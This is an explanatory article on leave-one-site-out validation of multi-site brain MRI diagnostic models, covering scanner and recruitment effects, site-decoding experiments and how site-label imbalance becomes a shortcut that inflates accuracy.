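# Leave-one-site-out validation of brain imaging models: what testing on unseen scanners and hospitals shows

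## What is a multi-site brain imaging model, and what does it mean to hold out a site?

A multi-site brain imaging model is a computer program that uses measurements from a person's brain scan to make a prediction, most often whether the person has a particular disorder. Researchers build it from scans collected at several hospitals or universities. Each of these places is called a site and has its own scanner, scanning protocol, staff and way of recruiting people. In leave-one-site-out validation, researchers build the model from the data of all sites but one, test it on people from the held-out site, and repeat this until every site has been held out once. The test matters because scans from different sites differ for reasons unrelated to disease, and a model meant for general use will have to work on scanners and patients that weren't in the data used to build it.

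### From a scan to a diagnosis

Most of these models start from one of two kinds of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). Structural MRI gives a still, three-dimensional picture of anatomy, which software turns into numbers. FreeSurfer, a widely used program, divides the cortex (the folded outer layer of the brain) into regions and computes the thickness, surface area and volume of each, as Bayer, Thompson and colleagues (2022) describe in *Site effects how-to and when*. Each person is then represented by a list of these measurements. *Using structural MRI to identify bipolar disorders*, a typical example, applied a classifier to such lists from 853 patients and 2,167 controls (people without the disorder) in 13 cohorts.

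Resting-state functional MRI records activity instead of anatomy. The person lies in the scanner without a task for some five to eight minutes, and every two or three seconds the scanner takes a new image of a signal that depends on the oxygen in the blood. Each small cube of brain, called a voxel, therefore yields a series of intensity values over time. If two places rise and fall together, researchers take this as a sign that they work together, and Dey, Rao and Shah (2012), in *Exploiting the brain's network structure in identifying ADHD subjects*, measure it with the ordinary correlation coefficient. For two time series u and v with means ū and v̄, that is

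r = Σ(uₜ − ū)(vₜ − v̄) / √[Σ(uₜ − ū)² · Σ(vₜ − v̄)²],

which runs from −1 (one rises whenever the other falls) through 0 to 1 (perfect step).

Abraham, Milham and colleagues (2016), in *Deriving reproducible biomarkers from multi-site resting-state data*, describe the usual four steps from a resting-state scan to a diagnosis: define brain regions, extract one time series per region, compute a connection strength for every pair of regions, and train a classifier on those strengths. They used 84 regions, which makes 84 × 83 / 2 = 3,486 pairs per person. Researchers choose the regions, and the number of connections can be much larger. Nielsen, Zielinski and colleagues (2013), in *Multisite functional connectivity MRI classification of autism*, used 7,266 regions, which gave 26.4 million connections for each of 964 people.

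The classifier is the part that maps the list of numbers, called features, to a diagnosis. In the simplest and still very common form it multiplies each feature by a weight and adds everything up:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b.

A score above zero means "patient" and a score below zero means "control". Training means choosing the weights so that the scores match diagnoses clinicians have already made. Neural networks replace the single sum with many layers of sums, but the input and output are the same. With thousands of features and only hundreds of people, many sets of weights will fit the training data perfectly, most of them by chance. Researchers therefore add a penalty on large weights (regularisation), which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

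### Why researchers pool sites

Scanning is expensive, and any one hospital has only so many patients with a given diagnosis. Children and people with psychiatric illness also move more in the scanner, which spoils images (*The ADHD-200 Consortium*, 2012). This led to a literature of small studies whose findings varied from one study to the next.

*Systematic misestimation of machine learning performance in neuroimaging studies of depression* reports 61% accuracy for a classifier on structural scans from 1,868 people, evenly split between depressed patients and controls. When the researchers imitated small studies by drawing samples from the same data, accuracy reached up to 95% in samples of 20 people and up to 75% in samples of 100. Schnack and Kahn (2016), in *Detecting Neuroimaging Biomarkers for Psychiatric Disorders*, found a similar decline across published schizophrenia studies, where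 small studies can reach 90% but the best result falls below 70% once there are more than 150 people per group. Rather than chance, they suspect that small studies do better because they can recruit similar people who live nearby, while large ones have to relax their criteria. Both explanations are probably partly right, so pooling data from several sites probably corrects lucky results and also makes the task harder and closer to what a clinic faces.

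Even the direction of an effect can differ between studies. For years the consensus was that depression strengthens connections within the default mode network, a set of regions more active at rest than during tasks. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2022) report in *The DIRECT consortium and the REST-meta-MDD project* that a Chinese consortium found slightly weaker connections in 848 patients than in 794 controls. They add that most earlier studies had scanned Caucasian patients, so ethnicity may explain part of the disagreement.

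Five collections supply much of the evidence on held-out sites:

- **ABIDE** (autism) released 1,112 datasets in August 2012, from 539 autistic people and 573 controls at 17 sites, according to ABIDE's *Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange I*. A second release, ABIDE II, added 487 autistic people and 557 controls, as Di Martino, O'Connor and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing studies of the connectome in autism*, report.
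- **ADHD-200** (attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder) published 776 scans from eight sites in March 2011, 285 of them from children and adolescents with the diagnosis.
- **ENIGMA** is less a dataset than a network of working groups, many of them devoted to a single disorder, which Thompson, Jahanshad and colleagues (2020), in *ENIGMA and global neuroscience*, trace across more than 40 countries.
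- **REST-meta-MDD** (major depressive disorder) holds resting-state data from 1,300 patients and 1,128 controls in 25 cohorts, which 17 Chinese hospitals shared.
- **ADNI**, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, has run since 2004 and follows the same people over years; ADNI recruits participants between 55 and 90 at 57 sites in the United States and Canada.

ADNI planned its data collection in advance, whereas ABIDE and ADHD-200 gathered scans that laboratories had already made for their own purposes, without prior coordination. As a result, the mix of patients and controls in ADHD-200 differs between sites. New York University contributed scans of 123 patients and 99 controls, while Washington University in St. Louis contributed scans of 61 controls and no patients.

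### Training data, test data and two scores

A model has to be tested on different people (the test set) from those used to build it (the training set). Varoquaux, Raamana and colleagues (2016) explain why in *Assessing and tuning brain decoders* with the example of a program that stores every scan it has seen with its diagnosis and looks up the answers. The program would make no mistakes on those scans but would be useless for anyone else.

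Since data are scarce, researchers reuse them by cross-validation. In k-fold cross-validation, they divide the people into k groups, or folds, train a model on all but one fold, test it on the remaining fold, and repeat until every fold has been the test set. With 200 people and k = 10, ten separate models each train on 180 people and are tested on the other 20, so every person is tested once. If the ten models together classify 130 of the 200 correctly, the cross-validated accuracy is 65%. Varoquaux and colleagues advise leaving out 10 to 20% of the data each time, because leaving out a single person gives unstable estimates. Even so, they find typical confidence intervals of 10% in brain imaging, so a difference of two or three points between models is usually weak evidence that one is better.

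Plain accuracy misleads when one group is larger than the other. The winning entry in a competition on the ADHD-200 data classified 94% of controls correctly but only 21% of patients. In a group of 80 controls and 20 patients, a method with those rates would classify about 79 people correctly, one fewer than a rule that calls everyone healthy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy among patients and the accuracy among controls. It is (94 + 21) / 2 = 57.5% for the winning entry and (100 + 0) / 2 = 50% for the rule that calls everyone healthy, which is chance for two classes.

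The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control, so it needs no cut-off between the two groups. Chance is again 0.5. Suppose two patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three controls score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The patient has the higher score in five of the six patient–control pairs, all but 0.4 against 0.7, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. If everyone above 0.5 is classified as a patient, one of the two patients and two of the three controls are classified correctly, and the balanced accuracy is only 58%. A badly placed cut-off can therefore give low accuracy even when the scores rank people well.

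### Holding out a site

Leave-one-site-out validation is cross-validation in which each fold is one whole site. With S sites it runs as follows.

1. Pick one site and set aside everyone from it.
2. Using only the people from the other S − 1 sites, carry out every step that depends on data: defining brain regions, tuning the penalty, choosing the weights.
3. Freeze the model, apply it to everyone from the site set aside, and record its scores.
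4. Discard the model, put the site back, pick the next one, and start again from step 2.
5. After S rounds, combine the results of all sites into one figure.

Papers differ in how they average results across the held-out sites. *Intelligent diagnosis of major depressive disorder with edge convolution and contrastive learning* runs ten folds, one for each of ten sites in REST-meta-MDD, and weights each site by its number of people so that small sites do not dominate the average. Other papers weight all sites equally.

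The usual alternative is random k-fold cross-validation on the pooled data. *Learning beyond Site Bias for OOD Generalization in Brain Networks* (2026) reports both schemes. In its random version, the researchers pool people from all sites and split them into ten folds with the same share of patients in each. ("OOD", out of distribution, refers to data unlike the training data.) If a dataset has 500 people, 50 from each of ten sites, then under a random ten-fold split a test person from site A has about 45 others from site A in the training set, scanned on the same machine and recruited in the same way, while under leave-one-site-out validation the training set has no one from site A.

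A compromise is to hold out several whole sites at a time. Splitting 20 sites into five folds of four takes five rounds of training instead of 20, and each test set is larger and more varied, but each model trains on only 16 sites instead of 19. Abraham and colleagues also keep sites whole in their ten-fold "inter-site" test. They compare it with an "intra-site" test, which keeps the proportions of sites and diagnoses the same in training and test data.

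| Scheme | What makes up a fold | Sites in the training data | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random k-fold | People drawn at random | All | How well does the model do on a new person from a known site? |
| Leave-one-site-out | Everyone from one site | All but one | How well does it do on a new person from an unknown site? |
| Folds of several whole sites | Everyone from a few sites | All but those few | The same, with fewer sites to learn from |

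A random split tests a model on new people from the sites it was trained on, while holding out a site tests it on people from a site it has never seen. The first test suits a hospital that contributed scans to the model and wants to use it only on its own future patients. Almost everyone else needs the second, since no collection will ever include every hospital. A random split can overstate a model's accuracy at other sites because the model can rely on whatever is peculiar to each training site. *The IQ-Motion Confound in Multi-Site Autism fMRI May Be Inflated* (2026) gives this leak of site information as its reason for holding out each of 19 ABIDE sites in turn.

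The ADHD-200 competition tested the same entries on both known and new sites. Its organisers released 197 further scans without diagnoses from six sites, two of which had no scans in the training data. Teams had to choose between three answers (typically developing, or one of two types of ADHD), and guessing would have scored between 33 and 39%. Average accuracy was 54.1% on scans from the known sites and 40.2% on scans from the two new ones. This is only weak evidence of how large the gap usually is, because there were only two new sites and they may have been harder to classify for reasons other than being new.

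### Site, scanner and study

Researchers have to choose what counts as a site. ABIDE counts 17 sites in its first release, Nielsen and colleagues count 16, and *A Framework for Comparison and Interpretation of Machine Learning Classifiers* lists 20, with separate entries for samples labelled UM_1 and UM_2. In ABIDE II, New York University contributed two collections from the same model of scanner but with different settings, and one contains only autistic people. The Kennedy Krieger Institute contributed a single collection that used two different head coils, the antennas that pick up the signal.

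One study can also span many scanners. *Utility of Harmonisation for Fixel‐Based Metrics* uses data from participants in ADNI's third phase, who were scanned on six scanner models. ADNI's equipment has also changed over time, and Arani, Borowski and colleagues (2025), in *Design and Validation of the ADNI MR Protocol*, describe efforts to keep two decades of images comparable while adopting new technology. *Automated quality control of T1-weighted brain MRI scans for clinical research datasets* therefore treats each combination of study and scanner, such as "ADNI Philips 1.5T", as a site. *Brain neuromarkers predict self- and other-related mentalizing* uses the term "leave-one-site-out" for a test on data from five studies, in which each "site" is in effect a study.

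How researchers define a site determines how new the held-out data are. If they count the two New York collections as separate sites and hold out one, the training set still includes scans from the same city and the same type of machine. It helps to check what the researchers left out before looking at a leave-one-site-out score.

### Held-out sites and external validation

External validation tests a finished model on data that were not used to build it and that came from a separate collection effort. Leave-one-site-out validation falls short of this in three ways. First, it doesn't test a finished model. With 20 sites, it tests 20 slightly different models and leaves no data to test the version trained on all 20, which is the one somebody might later use. Second, the held-out sites belong to the same collection as the rest. In REST-meta-MDD, for instance, every hospital ran the same processing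 software on its scans before sharing the results, which a hospital outside the consortium would not necessarily do. Third, researchers who try many designs and keep the one with the best leave-one-site-out score have used every site to make that choice, even though no model was trained on its own test site.

A second dataset may include sites that the model was trained on. Nine of the 16 institutions in ABIDE II had already contributed to ABIDE I, and some of their new collections continue the old ones, as Di Martino and colleagues note. For a model trained on ABIDE I, only the other seven institutions are unseen sites, even though none of the people in ABIDE II's main collections were in ABIDE I.

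## How much does a brain scan reveal about where it was taken?

The difference between a seen and an unseen site matters because scans from different hospitals are not interchangeable. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, shrank structural scans from six ABIDE sites to 12 × 12 × 12 voxels, each about 14 mm wide, and gave the 1,728 brightness values to a simple linear classifier. It identified the site with a balanced accuracy of about 96%, where guessing would give 17%. A classifier given the same values reached only about 67% for sex, where guessing gives 50%, and a regression explained 7% of the variation in age.

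Such differences between sites can come from the scanners or from the people scanned. In *Harmonization of resting-state functional MRI data across multiple imaging sites*, Yamashita, Yahata and colleagues (2019) use the term measurement bias for differences caused by the scanner and its settings, which would appear even if the same person were scanned at every site. They use sampling bias for differences that arise because sites recruit different kinds of people.

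### How equipment and settings change the image

An MRI scanner holds the head in a strong magnetic field, tips the hydrogen nuclei in the tissue out of alignment with a radio pulse, and records the faint signal they then give off. Grey matter, white matter and fluid differ in brightness because they recover from the pulse at different speeds. The brightness of a voxel in an ordinary scan has no physical unit and depends on the magnet, the antennas and the timing of the pulses as well as the tissue, so the same brain looks a little different on another machine. These differences also affect features computed from the scan, such as cortical thickness, which FreeSurfer measures by finding the borders of the grey matter in the image. A change in contrast moves those borders.

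A stronger magnet gives more signal and slows the recovery that structural scans rely on, so contrast changes even if every setting stays the same. *Effect of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Factors on Global and Regional Cortical Thickness* cites a study of 15 people by Han and colleagues in which the average cortex measured up to 0.17 mm thicker at 3 tesla than at 1.5 tesla, the two common field strengths. The cortex is about 2.5 mm thick, so the difference is nearly 7%.

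The head coil has a similar effect. Each of its antennas, or channels, is most sensitive to the nearest tissue, so coils with different layouts are most sensitive in different places. *Bias Introduced by Multiple Head Coils in MRI Research* compared an 8-channel and a 32-channel coil in 77 healthy people. Measured grey matter volume was 6.2% larger with the 32-channel coil, mainly in parts of the frontal and temporal lobes, and smaller in some other places. *The effect of head coil configuration and channel count* found that a 64-channel coil gave 1.5 to 1.7 times the signal-to-noise ratio of a 20-channel coil in every region examined.

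Manufacturers also write their own pulse sequences, the programmes of radio pulses and field changes that produce an image, which limits how far sites can agree on a protocol. Warrington, Torchi and colleagues (2025), in *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation*, tried to run the protocol of UK Biobank, a very large British health study, on scanners from Siemens, GE and Philips. One GE scanner needed a different anatomical sequence from all the others and recorded only 200 images per resting-state scan, while every other scanner recorded at least 400. Correction for image distortion also differed. Scanners locate the signal with magnetic fields that change steadily across the head, but the change becomes uneven towards the edges and distorts the image. The team used the built-in correction on the GE and Philips scanners but switched it off on the Siemens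 ones, where they considered the results inconsistent.

The scanner's manufacturer can matter more than anything else about a site. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study coordinates data collection at 21 American sites. In *Identifying reproducible individual differences in childhood functional brain networks*, researchers analysed 2,188 of its participants, aged nine or ten, and found large and reproducible effects of manufacturer on resting-state connections but no strong effects of site.

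In a functional scan, repetition time (TR) is the interval between one image of the brain and the next. A short TR yields more images but weakens each one, because the nuclei have less time to recover. In ABIDE II, TR ranges from 475 milliseconds in Oregon to 3,000 at two other sites, according to Xu, Xing and Guo (2026), in *A linked independent component analysis framework for characterizing site-effect patterns*. A five-minute scan would therefore contain about 630 images in Oregon and 100 at the other two sites. If successive images were independent, a weak correlation between two regions would have a standard error of about 0.04 with 630 images and 0.10 with 100. They aren't independent, so the real gap is smaller, but estimates of connections will still be noisier at some sites than at others.

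Xu and colleagues also tried to trace site effects to particular scanner settings. They split the grey-matter maps of 913 ABIDE II participants from 18 sites into 114 spatial patterns and found that 67 varied with site, 63 of them without any link to age, sex or diagnosis. The most stable pattern covered the whole brain, while others were local, for example in the brainstem. TR and echo time (the delay between the pulse and the recording) each predicted up to about 70% of the variation in how strongly people showed the whole-brain pattern. This probably overstates the effect of the settings themselves, because TR in these data partly indicates the manufacturer. The companies use the name for different intervals, so the listed structural TR is between 6 and 25 milliseconds at the GE and Philips sites that reported one and at least 900 at all but one of the Siemens sites.

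Scans from the same site can also change over time. *Measurement Variability Following MRI System Upgrade* compares scans of healthy volunteers under 50 taken before and after an upgrade from a Siemens Trio to a Prisma, within three to five months. The contrast-to-noise ratio of the cortex changed by about 30%, regional cortical volumes by up to 6.4% and regional thickness by up to 5.3%. Repeat scans agreed very well with each other both before and after the upgrade, so measurements were consistent on each system but differed between them.

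A scanner upgrade can hide the progression of a disease. In *Brain MRI detects early-stage alterations and disease progression in Friedreich ataxia*, a study of an inherited disorder that damages the cerebellum, measured cerebellar volume fell by 0.7% a year when both of a person's scans came from the same scanner model, but rose by 1.3% a year when the upgrade fell between them. A software update can also change an image. *A multi-session simultaneous EEG-fMRI dataset with repeated experience sampling* reports that an update switched on gradient correction by default, even though the researchers had kept their settings the same.

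Head motion blurs a scan and leaves faint ghost images, and *Estimation of head motion in structural MRI* cites evidence that software detects less grey matter in the affected scans. *Tourette syndrome research highlights 2015* describes an experiment in which 12 healthy adults either kept still or moved their heads on purpose. Grey matter volume appeared to fall by about 0.7% for every additional millimetre per minute of head motion, and even people who tried to lie still moved by about 3 mm per minute. The effect remained after the researchers excluded scans that failed a strict quality check.

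Motion depends partly on the people a site recruits, since children and patients move more. It also depends on how staff position the head, whether they hold it in place, and what the person looks at. In the cohort of *Behaviour-correlated profiles of cerebellar-cerebral functional connectivity observed in independent neurodevelopmental disorder cohorts*, people in the older scanner watched a film of their choice, while those in its replacement all watched the same specially made one. Films reduce motion and keep people awake, so a site that shows one will have different data from a site that shows a cross on a blank screen.

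### Separating the scanner from the people

In a normal multi-site dataset, each site has its own scanner and its own participants, so a difference between sites could come from either. Yamashita and colleagues separated the two by scanning the same nine healthy men, aged 24 to 32, at 12 sites in Japan, for a total of 411 sessions. Any systematic difference between sites in these data is therefore measurement bias. They then combined these scans with an existing resting-state dataset of 805 patients and controls from nine of the same sites. With 268 brain regions, each person has 35,778 connections, and almost a third of them differed significantly between sites in the larger dataset.

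The analysis is a linear regression, run separately for every connection. For a patient or control in group g at site k, the strength c of the connection is

c = μ + mₖ + s₍g,k₎ + d₍g₎ + e,

and for travelling volunteer j at site k it is

c = μ + mₖ + pⱼ + e.

Here μ is the overall average, mₖ the measurement bias of site k, s₍g,k₎ the sampling bias of site k for people in group g, d₍g₎ the effect of the disorder (zero for controls), pⱼ the effect specific to volunteer j, and e noise. Because mₖ is in both equations, the travelling volunteers' scans determine it, and the remaining difference between sites is sampling bias. Each set of biases must average zero across sites, because otherwise adding any amount to the biases and subtracting it from μ would fit the data equally well.

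If a connection's value among controls at one site is 0.10 above the average of all sites, and the travellers' values there are 0.06 above their own average, the regression attributes 0.06 to the scanner and the remaining 0.04 to the kind of people the site recruits.

To compare the effects, Yamashita and colleagues calculated each one's standard deviation across all 35,778 connections. A larger value means the effect moves connections further from their average.

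| Effect | Standard deviation across connections |
|---|---|
| Differences between individual travellers | 0.066 |
| Measurement bias | 0.041 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.038 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.033 |
| Autism | 0.030 |
| Sampling bias, controls | 0.027 |
| Sampling bias, patients with schizophrenia | 0.022 |
| Sampling bias, patients with depression | 0.021 |

On average, changing the scanner altered the connections more than any of the three disorders did. Measurement bias was significantly larger than the effect of depression at ten of the 12 sites and larger than the effect of schizophrenia at seven. Yamashita and colleagues call sampling bias comparable to the effects of the disorders, which slightly overstates it, since its average is below all three. At the site where it was largest, though, it exceeded the effect of depression. The figure for autism includes some sampling bias,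 because all the autistic participants came from one site.

The regression used only patients and controls from the six sites that followed a common protocol. Measurement bias is probably larger in collections such as ABIDE, where nobody coordinated the scanning.

A site effect is most dangerous to a diagnostic model when it resembles the disease. Yamashita and colleagues correlated the pattern of each site's measurement bias with the pattern of each disorder and found an average correlation of 0.13, ignoring the sign. The highest, 0.31, was between depression and the scanner at Showa University. Both correlations are modest, but a model trained to detect a faint pattern of depression could pick up some of that scanner's effect instead.

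The largest cause of measurement bias in the travellers' data was the phase-encoding direction, followed by manufacturer, coil and scanner model. Functional scans record a whole slice after one pulse, which makes them sensitive to small irregularities in the magnetic field near the air-filled sinuses. These stretch or squash the image along one axis, the phase-encoding direction, and the distortion reverses if a site records from front to back instead of back to front. When the researchers grouped the 12 sites by how similar their measurement biases were, the sites split first by this setting and then by manufacturer. Sites choose the direction in a menu, so they could easily remove this source of bias.

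If sampling bias comes only from chance differences in who volunteers, its variance is ξ²/N, where N is the number of people at the site and ξ² is the variance between people, and scanning more people would remove it. If each site instead draws on its own subpopulation, such as a hospital that sees more patients with a particular form of depression, the variance is σ² + ξ²/N, and σ² remains no matter how many people the site scans. The subpopulation model fitted the data better and better predicted the bias of a site that the researchers had left out. The evidence is thin, with six sites and a p-value of 0.047 for the prediction test, but it supports collecting data from more sites instead of more people at each one.

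Nine healthy young men are also a small and uniform sample for estimating scanner effects. The regression assumes that a scanner shifts the measured strength of a connection by the same amount in everyone, which might not hold for children or for older patients whose brains have shrunk. Warrington and colleagues scanned a more mixed group of 20 healthy adults on six scanners each, and nine of them several more times on one scanner. For some groups of features, one person's values varied as much between scanners as values varied between people on a single scanner. The problem was worse for functional and diffusion scans than for structural ones.

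A shared protocol does help. *Reliability of multi-site UK Biobank MRI brain phenotypes* describes a travelling study in which four sites used UK Biobank's protocol and got functional scans of similar quality. The researchers measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 if the differences between people stay the same from scan to scan. For six broad patterns of connectivity, it was 0.67 across all four sites and 0.75 across the Siemens sites alone, compared with 0.89 within UK Biobank. The researchers chose these patterns because single connections, which most classifiers use, are much less reliable.

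### Training a classifier to name the site

A more direct test is to train a classifier to identify the site from the scan. Souza, Wilms and colleagues (2023) did this in *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, using 1,880 structural scans from 41 sites in 12 studies, which they had gathered for work on Parkinson's disease. They trained a neural network on 80% of each site's scans, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this for three versions of the images.

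The network identified the correct site for 85% of the ordinary scans. Accuracy was also 85% after the researchers adjusted each scan's brightness values to match those of a reference brain (histogram matching), a common way of making scans comparable. In a third version of the scans, they replaced the brightness values with a measure of how much the tissue at each voxel had to grow or shrink when software warped the brain onto a standard atlas. This left little besides anatomy, but accuracy was still 54%.

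To check that the method doesn't find sites where there are none, Souza and colleagues shuffled all the scans into ten artificial sites of 188 each. Accuracy on all three versions fell to about 10%, which is what guessing gives.

The network tended to confuse sites that belonged to the same study, such as two sites in the Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative. It also tended to wrongly assign scans to OASIS, a study that contributed many scans from one site with several types of scanner. It recognised five sites with very high accuracy in every version of the images.

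Differences between the sites' participants probably helped the network tell the sites apart. On ordinary scans it placed 93% of healthy people at the right site but only 75% of patients. On the deformation maps it placed 74% of healthy people and 32% of patients correctly. In statistical tests, both disease status and scanner type contributed to its accuracy. Some of the studies recruited very different patients. One enrolled people who had just been diagnosed, while another aimed to cover the whole range of the disease. The 54% accuracy on the deformation maps may therefore reflect real differences in anatomy, errors in the warping, or both.

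In *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019) tried to make it hard for a model to tell which of two studies a brain scan came from. They matched 296 people from UK Biobank by age and sex with 296 from Cam-CAN, a study of healthy ageing in Cambridge. Both studies used 3-tesla Siemens scanners with 32-channel coils and very similar protocols. The researchers removed the skull from each image, evened out slow changes in brightness, aligned the brains and standardised the intensities. They then trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, to tell the two studies apart, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

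| Images after preprocessing | Alignment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brain scan | Rotation and shift only | 97.0% |
| Brain scan | Also stretched to a standard size | 98.8% |
| Grey-matter map (SPM12 software) | Rotation and shift only | 80.2% |
| Grey-matter map (SPM12 software) | Warped to a standard shape | 96.6% |
| Grey-matter map (FSL software) | Rotation and shift only | 93.2% |

Aligning the images more closely made the two studies easier to tell apart, perhaps because resampling leaves traces in the images. Glocker and colleagues could see no obvious difference by eye. The two groups were matched only on age and sex, so they may differ in other ways. But the participants were similar and all healthy volunteers, so the scanner more likely explains most of the accuracy.

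Scans also carry site information in much larger pools, where having more possible sources makes them harder to sort correctly. Rahbar cites work by Wachinger and colleagues, who assigned each of 35,320 scans to one of 17 studies with 71.5% accuracy.

All these experiments establish that site information is in the images and survives standard corrections. They don't establish that a diagnostic model uses it. A network that researchers train to name sites will pick up anything that helps with that task, whereas a network that they train on diagnoses gains from the same clues only if the site helps to predict the diagnosis. Souza and colleagues list this among the limits of their study: they identified possible shortcuts but did not show that a disease model takes them. (Glocker and colleagues did go on to vary how two groups, men and women, were spread over their two studies.)

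### Pretrained models

Since about 2023, researchers have increasingly built on foundation models, large networks that developers train on thousands of unlabelled scans and that others reuse for their own tasks. The evidence so far suggests that training on scans from so many people does not make a model give less weight to the scanner.

Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, tested two foundation models for functional MRI, BrainLM and SwiFT. They ran scans through the unchanged models and trained simple classifiers on the embedding, the list of numbers that a model outputs for each person. On ADHD-200 data, which they divided into nine sites, classifiers using BrainLM's embeddings reached up to 94% accuracy for the site but at most 68% for the diagnosis. With SwiFT, the best results were 89% for the site and 71% for the diagnosis.

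Diagnosis cannot explain why the embeddings differ by site. When Tao and colleagues used only controls from Peking and the Kennedy Krieger Institute, a classifier on SwiFT's embeddings separated the two sites perfectly, and it did the same with only patients. Adjusting for age and gender also made little difference to how BrainLM's embeddings clustered by site. The scanner doesn't explain all of the clustering either, because Peking contributed three batches from identical scanners with identical settings, and the third still formed its own cluster.

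Models for structural scans have the same problem. At the May 2026 meeting of ISMRM, a society for magnetic resonance research, Navarro and colleagues reported that embeddings from BrainIAC, a foundation model for brain MRI, still contain information about the site where a scan was taken.

Rahbar asked where the information comes from. The study used three copies of one network: one that its developers had trained on about 41,000 UK Biobank scans, one trained on CT scans, and one with random weights and no training at all. Rahbar scored them with balanced accuracy, rescaled so that 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect:

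d = (balanced accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K),

where K is the number of possible answers. For the six ABIDE sites, the last layer of the network scored 0.95 with brain training, 0.93 with CT training and 0.96 with none. On six different sites from ABIDE II the scores were 0.87, 0.79 and 0.88. Training did not put the site into the embeddings. It was already in the scans, and even a random network passes it on.

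After Rahbar adjusted the embeddings for age, sex and diagnosis, the site score kept at least 95% of its value, so these attributes explain little of it. Motion and other unrecorded differences between participants could still contribute. Rahbar also preprocessed the scans less than Glocker did, leaving the skull in and the heads unaligned, so the position of the head in the frame, or black margins where a scan covered too little, may have helped to identify the site. The comparison covers only two trained models with the same design, so another way of training might discard information about the site.

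Rahbar had no pretrained model to test on resting-state scans, so the analysis applied a linear classifier to the raw correlations between brain regions in 534 ABIDE participants. The classifier scored 0.81 for predicting site and 0.29 for predicting autism.

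## How does a model turn the site into a shortcut to the diagnosis?

A diagnostic model gains from recognising the site only if two conditions hold. First, the site must be identifiable from the scan. Rahbar found that a simple linear classifier rarely confused six ABIDE sites. Second, the share of patients must differ between sites, which is called site-label dependence, because the site gives no clue to the diagnosis when every site recruits as many patients as controls. If one site recruits mostly patients and another mostly controls, the site becomes a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but has nothing to do with the disease.

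### The site term in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule separates what a model can learn from the brain from what it can learn from the site. Let D be 1 for a patient and 0 for a control, b the features of the brain, and s the site. Then

P(D=1 | b, s) = p(b | D=1, s) · P(D=1 | s) / p(b | s),

and the same holds with D=0 in place of D=1. Dividing one equation by the other removes p(b | s), and taking logarithms turns the products into a sum:

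log [P(D=1 | b, s) / P(D=0 | b, s)] = log [p(b | D=1, s) / p(b | D=0, s)] + log [P(D=1 | s) / P(D=0 | s)].

The left side is the log-odds of disease for a person with brain b at site s. On the right, the log likelihood ratio (the brain term) is positive if such a brain is more common among the site's patients than among its controls. The log-odds of disease at the site (the site term) depend only on how many patients and controls the site recruited.

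If a person's brain features are twice as common among controls as among patients, the brain term is log ½ = −0.69. At a site where 80 of 100 people are patients, the site term is log 4 = 1.39, the sum is 0.69, and the probability of disease is 67%. At a site where 20 of 100 are patients, the site term is −1.39, the sum is −2.08, and the probability is 11%. The best possible model for these data would therefore diagnose a person with the same brain features as a patient at the first site and as a control at the second.

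Using the site to predict the diagnosis is sound within the study, because people recruited later in the same way at each site will include the same proportion of patients. But research sites usually decide how many patients to scan, so these proportions don't show how common the disorder is among the people a clinic examines. The site term has no meaning at a new site, where the model's scores will shift up or down depending on which training site the scans happen to resemble. Even a hospital that contributed training data would get misleading scores if the mix of its ordinary patients differed from that of its research volunteers.

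Rao, Monteiro and Mourao-Miranda (2017), in *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence of confounds*, define a confound as a variable that affects the images and whose association with the target in the sample differs from its association in the population where researchers want to use the model. Unequal shares of patients across sites would therefore be useful information if they matched the shares in the clinics that will use the model, but in research data they rarely do.

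The brain term also depends on s, because scanners change measurements. A cortical thickness that is typical of patients at one site may be ordinary at another. Recruiting the same share of patients at every site would remove the shortcut but not this problem.

In practice the model doesn't receive s, but the measurements it does receive depend on the site. Suppose there are four equally large sites. At two of them, 80% of participants are patients and the scanners measure an average cortical thickness of 2.6 mm. At the other two, 20% are patients and the average is 2.5 mm. If the disease has no effect on the cortex, the average is still 0.8 × 2.6 + 0.2 × 2.5 = 2.58 mm among patients and 2.52 mm among controls, so a classifier that uses thickness alone will treat a thick cortex as a sign of disease. If the disease actually thins the cortex by 0.03 mm, patients will still average 2.55 mm,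 and the classifier will get the direction of the effect wrong. At a new site where one machine scans everybody, it would do worse than guessing. A classifier with thousands of features can avoid that mistake by using the other features to identify the site, but then it can also add the site term to its score.

### How well the site alone can do

In a hypothetical dataset, four sites each scanned 100 people. At sites A and B, 80 of the 100 are patients, and at sites C and D, 20 are. The pooled data are balanced, with 200 patients and 200 controls. A rule that uses only the site, calling everyone from A and B a patient and everyone from C and D a control, is right about 80 people at each site, or 320 of 400, which is an accuracy of 80%. Balanced accuracy does not reveal the problem. It is also 80%, since the rule correctly labels 160 of the 200 patients and 160 of the 200 controls.

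To calculate the AUC, we can score each person by the share of patients at their site. There are 200 × 200 = 40,000 pairs of a patient and a control. In 160 × 160 = 25,600 of them, the patient comes from A or B and the control from C or D, so the patient has the higher score. In another 12,800 the scores are equal, and each tie counts as half. The AUC is (25,600 + 6,400) / 40,000 = 0.80.

A random split does not expose this rule. With ten folds, each training set includes about 90 people from every site, which is enough for a model to learn which sites have mostly patients. A model that recognised the four sites from their scans could therefore score 80% on a random split without learning anything about the disease. Large studies of schizophrenia or depression have usually scored lower.

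The calculation works for any number of sites. If site s has nₛ of the N people, and a share pₛ of them are patients, the best rule based on site alone has accuracy

accuracy = Σₛ (nₛ / N) · max(pₛ, 1 − pₛ).

The AUC is the sum over all pairs of sites

AUC = Σₛ Σₜ aₛ · cₜ · h(s, t),

where aₛ is the fraction of all patients who come from site s, cₜ is the fraction of all controls who come from site t, and h is 1 if pₛ is larger than pₜ, ½ if they are equal, and 0 otherwise.

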